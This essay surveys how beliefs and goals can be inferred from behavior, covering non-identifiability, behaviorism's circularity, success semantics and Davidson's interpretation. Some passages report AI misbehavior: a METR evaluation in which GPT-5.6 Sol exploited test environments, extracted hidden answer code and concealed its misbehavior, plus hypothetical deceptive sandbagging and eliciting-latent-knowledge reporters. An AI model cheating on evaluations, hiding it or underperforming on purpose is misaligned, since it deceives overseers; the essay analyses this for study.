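# Inferring beliefs and goals from behavior: circularity and joint non-identifiability

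## What does it mean to infer beliefs and goals from behavior?

Inferring beliefs and goals from behavior means using what an agent does to work out what it thinks the world is like and what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Philosophers have treated this inference mainly as a question about what beliefs and desires are. Economists rely on it when they predict how people will respond to an untried tax. Machine learning researchers use it to identify the goal of a human demonstration, so that a robot can pursue the same goal in other settings.

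All of them face the same problem, which is that beliefs and goals lead to action only in combination. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. An observer who can see the map will attribute this to a false belief, but one who can't see it could just as well conclude that the drone's goal was to cause a crash.

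### The terms and one formula

An agent's *policy* is the rule for what it does in each situation. The policy is the most an observer could learn from behavior, even by watching the agent forever in every situation it could meet.

A *belief* is how the agent takes the world to be, usually expressed as probabilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an AI system's belief as a probabilistic statement that follows from the system's internal model, such as 80% confidence that a certain decision will lead to a certain event. The paper treats this internal model as a mathematical stand-in that tracks the system's behavior, and makes no claim about the system's actual cognitive architecture. An agent's *world model* is its set of beliefs about what its actions lead to. Researchers represent it as either transition probabilities (the chance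 of each next state, given the present state and an action) or a causal model.

A *goal* is what the agent is trying to bring about. The simplest kind is a target condition, such as "the parcel is at the door". A *utility function* is more detailed. It assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the agent's score is the sum of these numbers over time.

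The *decision rule* is the procedure that turns beliefs and a goal into a policy; some papers call it a planner. The usual assumption is that agents maximize expected utility. In a lightly simplified form of Levine's notation:

π* = arg max_π Σ_τ Q(τ | π) · u(τ)

- τ is a trajectory, one complete course of events, including everything the agent observes and does along the way.
- u(τ) is the utility of that course of events. The goal enters here and nowhere else.
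- Q(τ | π) is the probability that the agent's world model assigns to τ if the agent follows policy π. The beliefs enter here.
- Σ_τ adds up the products over all trajectories, which gives the expected utility of π.
- arg max_π picks out the policy with the highest expected utility, written π*. This step is the decision rule.

The beliefs Q and the goal u enter the formula's sum only as factors of a product, and an observer sees neither factor. A change in Q can therefore offset a change in u and leave the same policy optimal. Real agents may also not maximize at all, but instead make random errors or follow shortcuts. This amounts to replacing arg max with some other procedure, which the observer then has to guess too.

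### A robot at a fork

Suppose a robot comes to a fork, with a parcel down one branch, and turns left. The robot either believes the parcel is on the left or believes it is on the right. It may want to reach the parcel or avoid it. Its decision rule may pick the action that best serves its goal or, because of something like a sign error in its code, the action that serves it worst. This gives eight possible combinations of belief, goal and decision rule.

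| Believes the parcel is | Wants to | Picks the | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | reach it | best action | left |
| left | reach it | worst action | right |
| left | avoid it | best action | right |
| left | avoid it | worst action | left |
| right | reach it | best action | right |
| right | reach it | worst action | left |
| right | avoid it | best action | left |
| right | avoid it | worst action | right |

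Four of the eight predict the left turn. The robot believes "left" in two of those four and "right" in the other two, so the turn alone gives no information about what the robot believes.

If we assume that the goal is "reach it" and the rule is "best action", only the first row still fits, so the robot must believe the parcel is on the left. Assuming the rule alone is not enough to determine the belief. A robot that always picks the best action might turn left to reach a parcel it believes is on the left, or to avoid one it believes is on the right. The odd-looking "worst action" rule therefore adds to the ambiguity but is not its only source.

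An observer who is partly confident about the goal and the rule can be partly confident about the belief. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether the robot believes "left" or "right", and is 90% sure that it wants the parcel and, independently, 95% sure that it picks the best action. A robot that believes "left" turns left if it wants the parcel and picks the best action, or if it wants to avoid the parcel and picks the worst action. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A robot that believes "right" turns left with probability 0.14. After seeing the robot turn left, the observer should therefore be 86% confident that it believes "left". If the observer is only 50% sure that the robot wants the parcel, the same calculation leaves the belief at 50%, however sure the observer is about the rule.

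When people explain a stranger's behavior, their answers cover the same kinds of possibility. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an experiment in which subjects saw an agent's movements among two donut stores and a noodle shop, with no information about its preferences and no assurance that its beliefs were accurate. Some subjects wrote that the agent did not know one donut store was open, others that it wrongly thought the noodle shop was open, and others that it preferred the other donut store. Another category of explanation was time inconsistency, a flaw in the decision rule that makes an agent's ranking of its options shift as time passes. Few answers fell outside these categories, and preferences and false beliefs were both more common explanations than time inconsistency.

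### Which facts the behavior leaves open

Two pairs of belief and goal are *observationally equivalent* when they produce the same behavior. The term comes from econometrics, where Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define it for any statistical model. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the observable data, and a model is *identifiable* if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. The *identified set* contains every explanation that fits both the behavior and the assumptions. At the fork, this set has four members when the decision rule is also unknown.

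Dufour and Hsiao also define identifiability for a single feature of a structure. A feature is identifiable if it is the same in all observationally equivalent structures. This notion is often more useful, since an observer may want to know only the robot's belief and not its goal. At the fork, even the belief alone is not identifiable. However, a conditional holds in all four surviving combinations: if the robot wants the parcel and picks the best action, then it believes that the parcel is on the left.

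More data of the same kind would not help. Heckman (2023) defines two parameter values as observationally equivalent if both are compatible with everything that can be known from the data. Suppose an experimenter puts the parcel in plain view, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the robot's whole policy is to turn toward it. The robot may have accurate eyes and want the parcel, or have eyes that swap left and right and want to avoid it. Reversing the decision rule gives two more combinations that produce the same policy. A thousand further trials would make the observer more certain of the policy but would not rule out any of the four combinations.

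The difficulty grows with the size of the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods economists and computer scientists use to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. It treats an agent's policy as a function of the reward function, the agent's beliefs about transition probabilities, and a discount factor, which is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. Without further restrictions, the policy is not enough to recover all three. By the survey's count, an agent with 10 possible states and 3 actions has a policy with 20 free parameters, while the reward function, beliefs and discount factor behind it have 321. Manski (2004) similarly argues in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices under uncertainty may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that economists commonly respond by assuming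 particular expectations.

An observer must know an agent's goal and decision rule to infer its beliefs from its behavior, but sometimes that is not enough. It is enough at the fork, because the robot has only two possible beliefs and a single turn shows which one it holds. When an agent's beliefs can be richer, a range of them may still fit its behavior. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, the observer knows that a medical AI system chooses between two treatments to maximize the average of some outcome, and that it correctly predicts the effects of both for ordinary patients. Some new patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. One world model that matches everything observed so far gives these patients an expected outcome of 0.2 under the first treatment and 0.8 under the second. Another model that matches equally well gives 0.8 and 0.4. The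 observer cannot tell which model the system has, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

### Circularity is a different complaint

An older objection sounds similar but has a different remedy. Mid-twentieth-century behaviorist philosophers hoped to define each mental state by the behavior it disposes a person to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the best-known technical objection to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, both writing in 1957. A desire to stay dry disposes someone to carry an umbrella only if they believe it might rain, and that belief disposes them to carry one only if they want to stay dry. Defining either state therefore requires mentioning the other, so the circularity is in what the words "belief" and "desire" mean.

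Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, describes the standard way to avoid this circularity, known as the Ramsey–Lewis method after the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. The method defines all the mental states at once by their causal roles. In the umbrella example, we would posit roughly that there are internal states x and y such that dark clouds tend to cause x, a past soaking tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause umbrella-carrying. To believe that it will rain is then to be in state x of such a pair. The description of these roles uses no mental terms, so the definitions aren't circular. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, have long used this method. Schlosser argues that behaviorists can use it too, provided they accept that behavioral dispositions have causes inside the agent.

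None of this helps the observer at the fork. Suppose the robot's engineers define its belief as the content of one memory register and its goal as the content of another. These definitions aren't circular, because neither mentions the other state, but someone who sees only the left turn still faces the same four combinations.

Terms can also depend on each other and still be identifiable, if there are enough constraints. Neither x + y = 5 nor x − y = 1 determines x unless y is known, but together they have exactly one solution, x = 3 and y = 2. The first equation alone has infinitely many solutions, and an observer who has only an agent's behavior is in roughly this position.

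### Two of the three determine the third

Much technical work gets its extra constraint by taking one of the unknowns as given. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) sort this work by which of three elements (policy, goal and world model) is derived from the other two. Planning computes a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal, typically as a reward function, from a policy and a world model. Their own result derives a world model from a policy and a goal. They prove it for goal-conditioned agents, which take a goal as input and act to achieve it, so an experimenter can observe the same agent under different goals.

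At the fork, an engineer who knows the robot's map and goal can predict which way it will turn. An observer who sees the turn can infer the goal if they know the map, or the map if they know the goal.

All three inferences also depend on the decision rule, which is not listed as a fourth element because the researchers assume it. Richens and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as assuming that the policy is optimal. Their own theorem assumes only that the agent's chance of reaching each goal is within a set margin of the best achievable chance. Even with the decision rule fixed, one policy for one task is usually not enough. Fully determining a reward function requires optimal policies from several environments, and determining the transition probabilities requires policies for several goals.

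The model that Richens and colleagues recover describes how the environment actually works, up to a margin of error, and not necessarily what the agent believes about it. An agent with a badly mistaken model may fail too often for their theorem to apply. To recover the agent's own model, including its mistakes, they instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model, whatever the world is actually like. The observer then has to assume that the agent acts consistently with its model, because failure in the real world no longer counts as evidence against this.

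The scheme has no arrow from the policy alone to both the goal and the world model. Levine writes that recovering the two together from behavior is impossible even in principle without further assumptions, because the same behavior fits many pairings of them. An unknown decision rule adds to the ambiguity.

This bears directly on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows when nobody can check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and has a component that answers questions. The component could translate what the system has worked out about the diamond, or it could predict what a human watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same answers to training questions that humans label correctly, so those answers cannot show which method training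 has produced. The methods give different answers only when something has happened to the diamond that the camera does not show.

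## Why does knowledge defined by successful action need a goal?

If an observer can't rely on a machine's answers about what it knows, they could look instead at what its knowledge enables it to do. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, explored this approach in a series of online posts. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means in purely physical terms for knowledge to build up in some region of a system, such as part of a shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. In the discussion below the post, he says he might switch off a robot vacuum cleaner that had acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, but would worry less about one that had only recorded some videos of people. He would not want to judge what the machine knows by asking it, or even by watching how it bets, because a deceptive machine might lose money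 on purpose to seem unintelligent.

Flint first rejects definitions based on resemblance or shared information, partly because they imply that a go-kart that only records its sensor data knows more than one that plans its turns. Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) instead tries defining knowledge as whatever precipitates effective goal-directed action. Flint's attempt to turn this definition into a physical test shows the goal's role in it.

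### The satellite tracker and the go-kart

Suppose a computer is scanning the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. The computer starts with no information about where the satellite is, and gradually combines noisy radio observations into an estimate. In this example, with invented numbers, the sky has ten sectors, and the computer starts with an 80% chance of eventually hitting the satellite, whichever sector it is in. Just before transmitting, the computer has settled on sector 4. Its chance is now 99% if the satellite is there and zero otherwise. Averaged over the ten sectors, its chance of success has fallen from 80% to about 10%.

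The fall does no harm if the satellite is in sector 4. Flint concludes that as an agent gains knowledge, it commits itself more and more to the world being a certain way. He finds the same pattern in a person who grows up without technology and then learns to use a search engine. This person does better in the actual world, but would do worse in the many possible worlds where search engines give false information.

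The go-kart example turns this sensitivity into a test. One kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the coming turn and plans its steering accordingly. Suppose someone could freeze the world just as the kart enters a right turn and swap that turn for a left one. The kart would handle the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally, because it has already partly committed to going right. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. The swap makes no difference to this kart, which would have bumped its way around the left turn anyway.

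Flint's general procedure is to "kidnap" an agent from one environment, put it in another, and compare its performance there with how it would have performed had it started there. He repeats this for many environments similar to the original one. The agent's knowledge of its original environment is the extent to which the move makes its performance systematically worse. In symbols:

K = (1/n) Σ_e [P(e, started) − P(e, moved)]

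- e is one of the n environments into which the experimenter moves the agent.
- P(e, started) is the agent's performance in e if it was there from the start.
- P(e, moved) is its performance in e if it arrived there partway through.
- K is the average loss from being moved, which serves as the measure of knowledge.

### The performance measure is a goal

P plays the same role in this formula as the utility function u does in the formula for a rational policy, and somebody has to choose it. Flint's description of the kart assumes that a good performance is a fast, clean lap. The table below uses invented numbers to show what happens if we choose a different P.

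| Kart | Arrival at the left turn | Seconds to get through | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | started on this track | 10 | 0 |
| Camera | moved here mid-turn | 14 | 2 |
| Bumping | started on this track | 18 | 3 |
| Bumping | moved here mid-turn | 18 | 3 |

If P rewards speed by subtracting one point per second, moving the camera kart lowers its score by 4 points, so it has knowledge of the track it came from. If P instead rewards collisions at one point each, the kart scores 0 when it starts on the left-turn track and 2 when it arrives mid-turn. The loss is now −2, which means the move improved the kart's performance, so by Flint's definition it has no knowledge. The kart's camera, program and movements are the same in both calculations.

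The score also affects what the kart appears to know. With the satellite tracker, we infer what the computer believes from where its chance of success peaks. A camera kart already steering right gets through fastest if the track goes right, but hits more walls if the track goes left. It therefore seems to believe that the track turns right if we score it on speed, but left if we give it points for collisions.

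We assume a kart is for racing because of what we already know about karts, not because the test shows it. An engineer could build a demolition derby kart that used the same kind of camera to aim at walls. Moving this kart mid-turn would make it miss some walls, so the test would detect its knowledge if P rewarded collisions but might not if P rewarded speed. The test works for each kart if P matches that kart's actual goal. With an unfamiliar machine, the observer would have to find out the goal first.

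The result for the bumping kart is more secure. The kart behaves identically whether or not anyone moves it, so its loss is zero on every score that depends only on its behavior. Dropping P and counting any change in behavior as knowledge would preserve this result, but it would also attribute knowledge to a kart whose steering had jammed to the right, which would behave differently after the move but need not contain any model of the track. Flint's version has a little of this problem too, because a jammed wheel slows the kart.

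### The ship that sinks with its map

Flint gives up the definition because of a different example. The crew of a sailing ship draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depends on the map, so comparing performances would not detect the knowledge. Yet anyone aboard could have watched the map taking shape, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge. He also has a practical reason for caring about unused knowledge. In the comments on his opening post, he writes that a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology would concern him whether or not it acted on the model.

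One reader replied that people credit the ship with knowledge only because they expect someone to be able to read a map. Another, in the comments on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried to include the map's user in the definition. Under this proposal, a parchment contains knowledge about a coastline, accessible to a certain navigator, to the extent that the navigator can adapt their behavior to the coastline by looking at the parchment alone.

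The commenter then gave three conditions for saying that a helmsman uses the map. Changing the map must change how the helmsman steers. There must be a target, such as reaching a certain village by a certain time, that the helmsman would reach from more starting conditions with the map than without it. Seeing the coastline must help the helmsman a great deal without the map but add little with it. For a map that nobody is using, the commenter suggested asking whether some small change, such as bringing the map aboard, would lead the helmsman to use it.

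This handles the sunken ship, but the commenter noticed that it fails for a helmsman navigating on the other side of the world. Bringing the map aboard would change nothing, because this helmsman has no reason to consult it. They would use it only if they wanted to go somewhere else, and giving them a new destination is not a small change to the agent. The commenter left the problem unsolved. The target in the definition is a goal, so a map irrelevant to the helmsman's actual goal does not count as knowledge accessible to them.

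Another suggestion from the same discussion comes closer to avoiding goals by treating information as a limit on what an agent can do. A medieval smith who cannot distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way, and a smith who learns to distinguish them is free to treat them differently. This describes what the smith knows without saying what the smith wants. But an observer can't infer that knowledge from the smith's behavior, because a smith who hammers both kinds identically may be unable to tell them apart or may be making something for which the difference doesn't matter.

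Flint accepted part of this when another commenter, Chris Leong, doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would have a neat definition. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there is no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe that any intelligent species could decode. Presumably the artifact would help with many goals and the rock with few, but describing that difference still involves goals.

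### Success semantics

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a similar definition of belief in 1927. He considered a chicken that has learned from bad experiences to avoid a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and not otherwise. Ramsey suggested that any set of actions that is useful exactly when some proposition p is true might be called a belief that p.

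Whether an action is useful depends on what the chicken needs or wants. J. T. Whyte made this explicit in 1990, when he developed Ramsey's remark into a theory called success semantics. In this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it prompts will succeed. An action succeeds when it satisfies the desire that combined with the belief to cause it.

Suppose the robot at the fork has an internal state B that, combined with a desire for the parcel, makes it turn left. This turn satisfies the desire if the parcel is on the left, so according to success semantics, B is the belief that the parcel is on the left. If the desire is instead to avoid the parcel, the same turn succeeds if the parcel is on the right, so B is the belief that the parcel is on the right.

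Whyte's formula applies to every desire a belief might combine with, but considering several desires can still leave the belief's content undetermined. Suppose the robot has two desire states, D1 and D2. With B and D1 it turns left, and with B and D2 it turns right. We can interpret B as the belief "left", D1 as wanting the parcel and D2 as wanting to avoid it. But we can also interpret B as the belief "right", D1 as wanting to avoid the parcel and D2 as wanting it. Under both interpretations, every action succeeds exactly when the belief behind it is true. Adding more desires doesn't help if the second interpretation can reverse each of them too.

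To choose between these interpretations, we need to know what at least one of the desires is for. Using a parallel account of desire to settle this would be circular. On that account, a desire is for whatever outcome the actions it causes would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true. This explains the content of desires by the content of beliefs, but success semantics already explains the content of beliefs by the content of desires.

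### The objection of 1957

This is a version of the circularity objection that Chisholm and Geach had raised against behaviorism. Place (1999) lists Geach among the critics of Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher most closely associated with the behaviorist view of mind. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm starts from a thesis of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. In Chisholm's version, describing attitudes such as belief and desire requires a kind of language that we never need for merely physical things. He tests the thesis by trying to define such attitudes without that language, and picks expectation as the most promising case.

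Suppose that to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfill or its absence would disrupt, where "fulfill" might mean something like reinforcement and "disrupt" something like surprise or shock. To cover ordinary cases, this definition has to bring back words for beliefs and desires. Say Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within 25 minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, nothing in him is fulfilled, so the definition has to add that he recognizes her. If he goes to the railroad station thinking it is the bus terminal, he may be surprised to find her there, so it has to add what he believes about where he is. If he doesn't care much about his aunt and is busy satisfying more pressing desires, her absence disrupts nothing, so it has to add how much he wants to meet her.

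A footnote in the same chapter discusses a 1946 definition by R. B. Braithwaite that anticipates Whyte's. Braithwaite suggested that someone believes p if, given their "springs of action", they act in a way that tends to fulfill these if p is true and not if p is false. Chisholm objects that this definition needs an account of springs of action that does not mention wishes. He adds that some people have correctly believed that the water below Niagara Falls is deep and have wished to survive going over the falls, but have acted in a way that did not tend to satisfy that wish. Survival depends on more than the depth of the water. In success semantics, then, a true belief guarantees success only if the agent's other relevant beliefs are also true, so we cannot work out the content of one belief in isolation.

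Chisholm did allow that we might be able to describe some simple expectancies of infants and animals in terms of reinforcement or frustration alone.

### Fixing some desires first

In 1991, Whyte replied to the circularity by proposing that reinforcement lets us identify the content of some basic desires without mentioning beliefs. A basic desire is for the outcome that both removes the desire and makes the agent more likely to repeat the behavior that led to it. Eating cherries, for example, removes a desire to eat cherries and reinforces the behavior that led to eating them. Once the content of a few desires is fixed this way, success semantics can give the content of the beliefs that combine with them, and those beliefs can then help fix the content of further desires.

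In the fork example, suppose that getting the parcel makes the robot stop searching and makes it more likely to search the same way next time. We then have a reason to say it wanted the parcel, without assuming anything about what it believed. The interpretation with all the desires reversed no longer fits.

Whyte saw that the account needs more work. If someone slips cherries into your bag without your noticing, you have the cherries you wanted, but nothing reinforces what you did to get them. And if you can't taste the difference, imitation cherries might end your desire for real ones and reinforce the behavior that led to them. Whyte therefore added that the outcome must continue to end the desire and reinforce the behavior however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, you would notice the cherries in your bag and reject the imitations.

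Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that deciding what counts as an improvement already requires assumptions about what the person wants. This is slightly overstated, because one could define an improvement neutrally, as the ability to respond differently to more differences in the world. But most such differences are irrelevant. If someone wants cherries, the ability to recognize imitations is relevant and the ability to see subatomic particles is not, and we know this because we know what the desire is for. Better senses might also change the desire. A person who could taste small differences in acidity might come to want only cherries of a particular kind.

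The account is more convincing for simple states such as itches and thirst, where relief ends the urge whether or not the agent has any belief about it. A theory could start there and build up to desires for objects in the outside world. Even so, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that success semantics has unsolved problems.

Whyte's criterion also implies that a go-kart with a fixed program has no basic desires, however well it plans its turns, because it never becomes more likely to do anything. One could instead look for its goals in the process that produced the program, as theories that derive goals from selection or training do.

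### Defining both at once

The other reply is the Ramsey–Lewis method, which defines beliefs and desires together instead of fixing some desires first. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) introduces the method with a story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y and Z conferred in a bar last week, that Y set a time bomb, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names, and the story introduces each of them partly through the others. Still, if the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

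Lewis treats the words for mental states in the same way. Here the story is a collection of platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behavior affect one another, and the mental states are whatever internal states make most of those platitudes true. Lewis doesn't object to circular definitions. He writes that colors and color sensations might each be correctly defined in terms of the other, even though nobody could learn both meanings from those definitions alone.

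Like simultaneous equations, though, a joint definition may have more than one solution. The equations x + y = 5 and xy = 6 are true if x = 2 and y = 3, and also if x = 3 and y = 2, so they don't determine x, even though they are neither circular nor vague.

Lewis recognized this possibility. If the detective's story were also true of Green, White and Scarlet, Lewis would be inclined to call the story false and to say that "X" names nobody, much as "the moon of Mars" names no moon because Mars has two. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he considers letting the names refer to one of the solutions, but finds "no nonarbitrary way to choose" among them. He thinks scientists can reasonably hope for a theory with only one solution.

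That hope depends on how many already understood words the theory can use. The philosopher John Winnie had offered a proof that scientific theories always have several solutions. Lewis accepted the proof, but pointed out that it lets some of the theory's old words change meaning from one solution to the next. His own method defines new terms using every word people already understand, and keeps the usual meanings fixed. Lewis writes that he would not be surprised if someone who tried to define theoretical terms using only words for observations ran into multiple solutions, but that this would not be his problem. Anyone who has only an agent's behavior to go on does face this problem.

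We can check this on the robot that turns toward a parcel in plain view. Suppose an engineer finds that one memory register changes with the parcel's position, another never changes, and the two together control the steering. Assume also two platitudes, that an agent goes toward a place if it wants something it believes is there, and that it goes elsewhere if it wants to avoid that thing. These allow two solutions. The first register may hold a true belief about where the parcel is and the second a desire for it, or the first may hold a false belief and the second a desire to avoid the parcel. A third platitude, that seeing a thing somewhere tends to cause the belief that it is there, rules out the false belief. So the joint definition gives a unique answer here only because it includes the assumption that the robot's perception is accurate. Lewis later asked what else might exclude perverse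 interpretations of this kind.

### One model and three time horizons

Measurements of what AI models can do also depend on a score. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR ran the model in its ReAct agent harness, the software that lets a model act on the tasks, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with that harness.

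METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. For example, some of the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about a hidden test suite. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting the attempts in the same set of runs as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but leaves no data for several informative long tasks.

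METR was measuring capability, not knowledge, but the cheating attempts resemble the camera kart's collisions. Finding a way into a hidden test suite takes some knowledge of the environment. This knowledge contributes to success if the goal is to pass the tests, but using it makes the attempt a failure and lowers the score if the goal is to solve the task within the rules. METR's rule is reasonable because METR wants to find out how well the model solves tasks under the expected constraints, but the runs themselves don't determine that purpose.

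The estimates are uncertain for reasons beyond the choice of rule. An estimate above 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. A model that extracts hidden source code might want a high score regardless of the rules, or might believe the rules allow the extraction. The second explanation is less plausible if the model hides what it did, and METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehavior as well as cheat.

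METR instead judged the model's capabilities from further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

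## How do Davidson, Lewis and Dennett choose among rival interpretations?

An interpreter who doesn't know an agent's goal has to choose a belief and a goal together, and some pairs seem far more sensible than others. The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Dennett each tried to explain why. All four start by treating the agent as largely rational. They disagree about what else the interpreter needs, and about whether it matters if more than one interpretation remains.

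### Davidson's three unknowns

Davidson pointed out that asking an agent what it believes introduces another unknown, the meaning of the agent's words. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have a false belief about where that mast stands, or may have a true one and use the word "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. The remark fits both explanations.

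Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, concludes that an interpreter who starts without detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and intentions must work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together, rather than settling the meanings first. He compares this with decision theory, where choices depend on both probabilities and utilities, and Ramsey had devised a way to measure both.

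This view is a form of holism, because it holds that each attitude has its content only within a larger system of attitudes. For example, nobody can believe that a gun is loaded without also believing that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable physical object.

Davidson had set out a procedure in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Its evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, but Davidson thought an interpreter could recognize it without knowing what the sentence means. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

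1. Look for logical structure. Patterns in which sentences speakers accept or reject together can reveal their words for "not", "and" and "all".
2. Turn to sentences that speakers accept at some times and not at others. If Kurt and other German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near them, and not otherwise, conclude that the sentence is true when it is raining near the speaker.
3. Interpret the remaining sentences, including theoretical ones and those that speakers disagree about, using the words that the earlier steps have already interpreted.

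In 1980 Davidson extended this into a unified theory of thought, meaning and action, which adds desire. The interpreter now starts with evidence about which of two sentences an agent would prefer to be true. Using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the interpreter works out from these preferences how probable and desirable the agent finds each sentence, before knowing what any of them mean. The interpreter then looks at how the probabilities change with the agent's surroundings. Suppose an agent gives a sentence a probability of 0.9 when rain is falling nearby and 0.1 when it isn't, and strongly prefers the sentence to be false. The sentence probably means that it is raining, so the agent wants to stay dry.

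This procedure yields the goal, so nobody has to supply it at the start. But it only works for an agent with preferences about sentences, which a go-kart doesn't have, and it relies on the principle of charity at every step.

### What charity contributes

Charity has two requirements, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the agent's attitudes mostly consistent with each other and its actions reasonable in light of them. Correspondence requires the interpreter to treat the agent as responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would in its place. This makes most of the agent's simpler beliefs true, at least by the interpreter's standards.

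Four combinations of belief, goal and decision rule predict a left turn at the fork. Coherence rules out the two in which the robot picks the action that serves its goal worst. In the remaining two, the robot either believes the parcel is on the left and wants it, or believes the parcel is on the right and wants to avoid it. Correspondence rules out the second if the parcel is in plain view on the left. If the parcel is out of sight, correspondence rules out neither, because the robot has had no chance to respond to where the parcel is.

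Davidson thought that interpretation requires charity, because if we interpret someone as mistaken about nearly everything to do with rain, we lose our reason for saying that their beliefs are about rain at all. This is a good argument against ascribing error everywhere, but a weaker one against ascribing a particular error, and the rival interpretation at the fork requires only one. Economists who assume that people's expectations are accurate rely on a counterpart of Davidson's principle of correspondence, and their assumption is no more certain to hold in any single case.

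Charity can also extend to desires. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, quotes Davidson's earlier remark that we should try to interpret a person as "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own standards. This is often a sensible assumption about people. But if we are trying to find out what a machine wants, assuming that it wants what we would want presupposes the answer.

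### Do rival interpretations differ only as temperature scales do?

Davidson expected more than one interpretation to remain acceptable, and thought this was harmless. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 describe how much someone values three options, he wrote, then −17, −2 and 13 describe it just as well. The second set comes from multiplying the first by 15 and subtracting 32, which preserves the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. He compared rival interpretations with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

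Some differences between interpretations are certainly like this. Doubling every utility, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change a rational agent's choices, so nobody needs to ask which numbers are the real ones.

The two interpretations that pass the coherence test at the fork are a harder case. We can convert one into the other by replacing "left" with "right" and "reach" with "avoid" throughout. But if the parcel is on the left, the robot has a true belief on one interpretation and a false belief on the other, whereas converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes an accurate thermometer inaccurate. Knowledge requires true belief, so whether the robot knows where the parcel is depends on which interpretation we choose.

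Davidson could reply that the principle of correspondence would exclude the interpretation with the false belief. That may be right when the parcel is in view, but then charity has excluded that interpretation before the comparison with scales applies. The comparison describes the interpretations that remain if charity succeeds, and gives no reason to think that it will.

Rival world models can also lead to different predictions about what an agent will do next, as in the medical example from Bellot and colleagues. For patients who also take the second drug, the expected outcome under the second treatment, according to the system's model, could be anywhere from 0.4 lower to 0.8 higher than under the first. Rival models can therefore differ on which treatment has the higher expected outcome, whereas changing the temperature scale never changes which of two days was warmer.

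### Lewis starts from the physical facts

Lewis gives the interpreter much more to work with. He imagines knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his movements, the particles that compose him, his history, and what would have happened to him under other conditions. The problem is to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. Lewis is asking how, and how completely, the physical facts determine the mental ones, rather than proposing a practical method. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts this with Davidson's restriction to behavior and applies Lewis's approach to AI systems.

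Lewis proposes six constraints on a solution:

- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires roughly what we would if we had lived his life. Where his evidence was misleading, we should ascribe the errors we would have made ourselves.
- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements. Ideally, whatever he does has the highest expected utility of his options.
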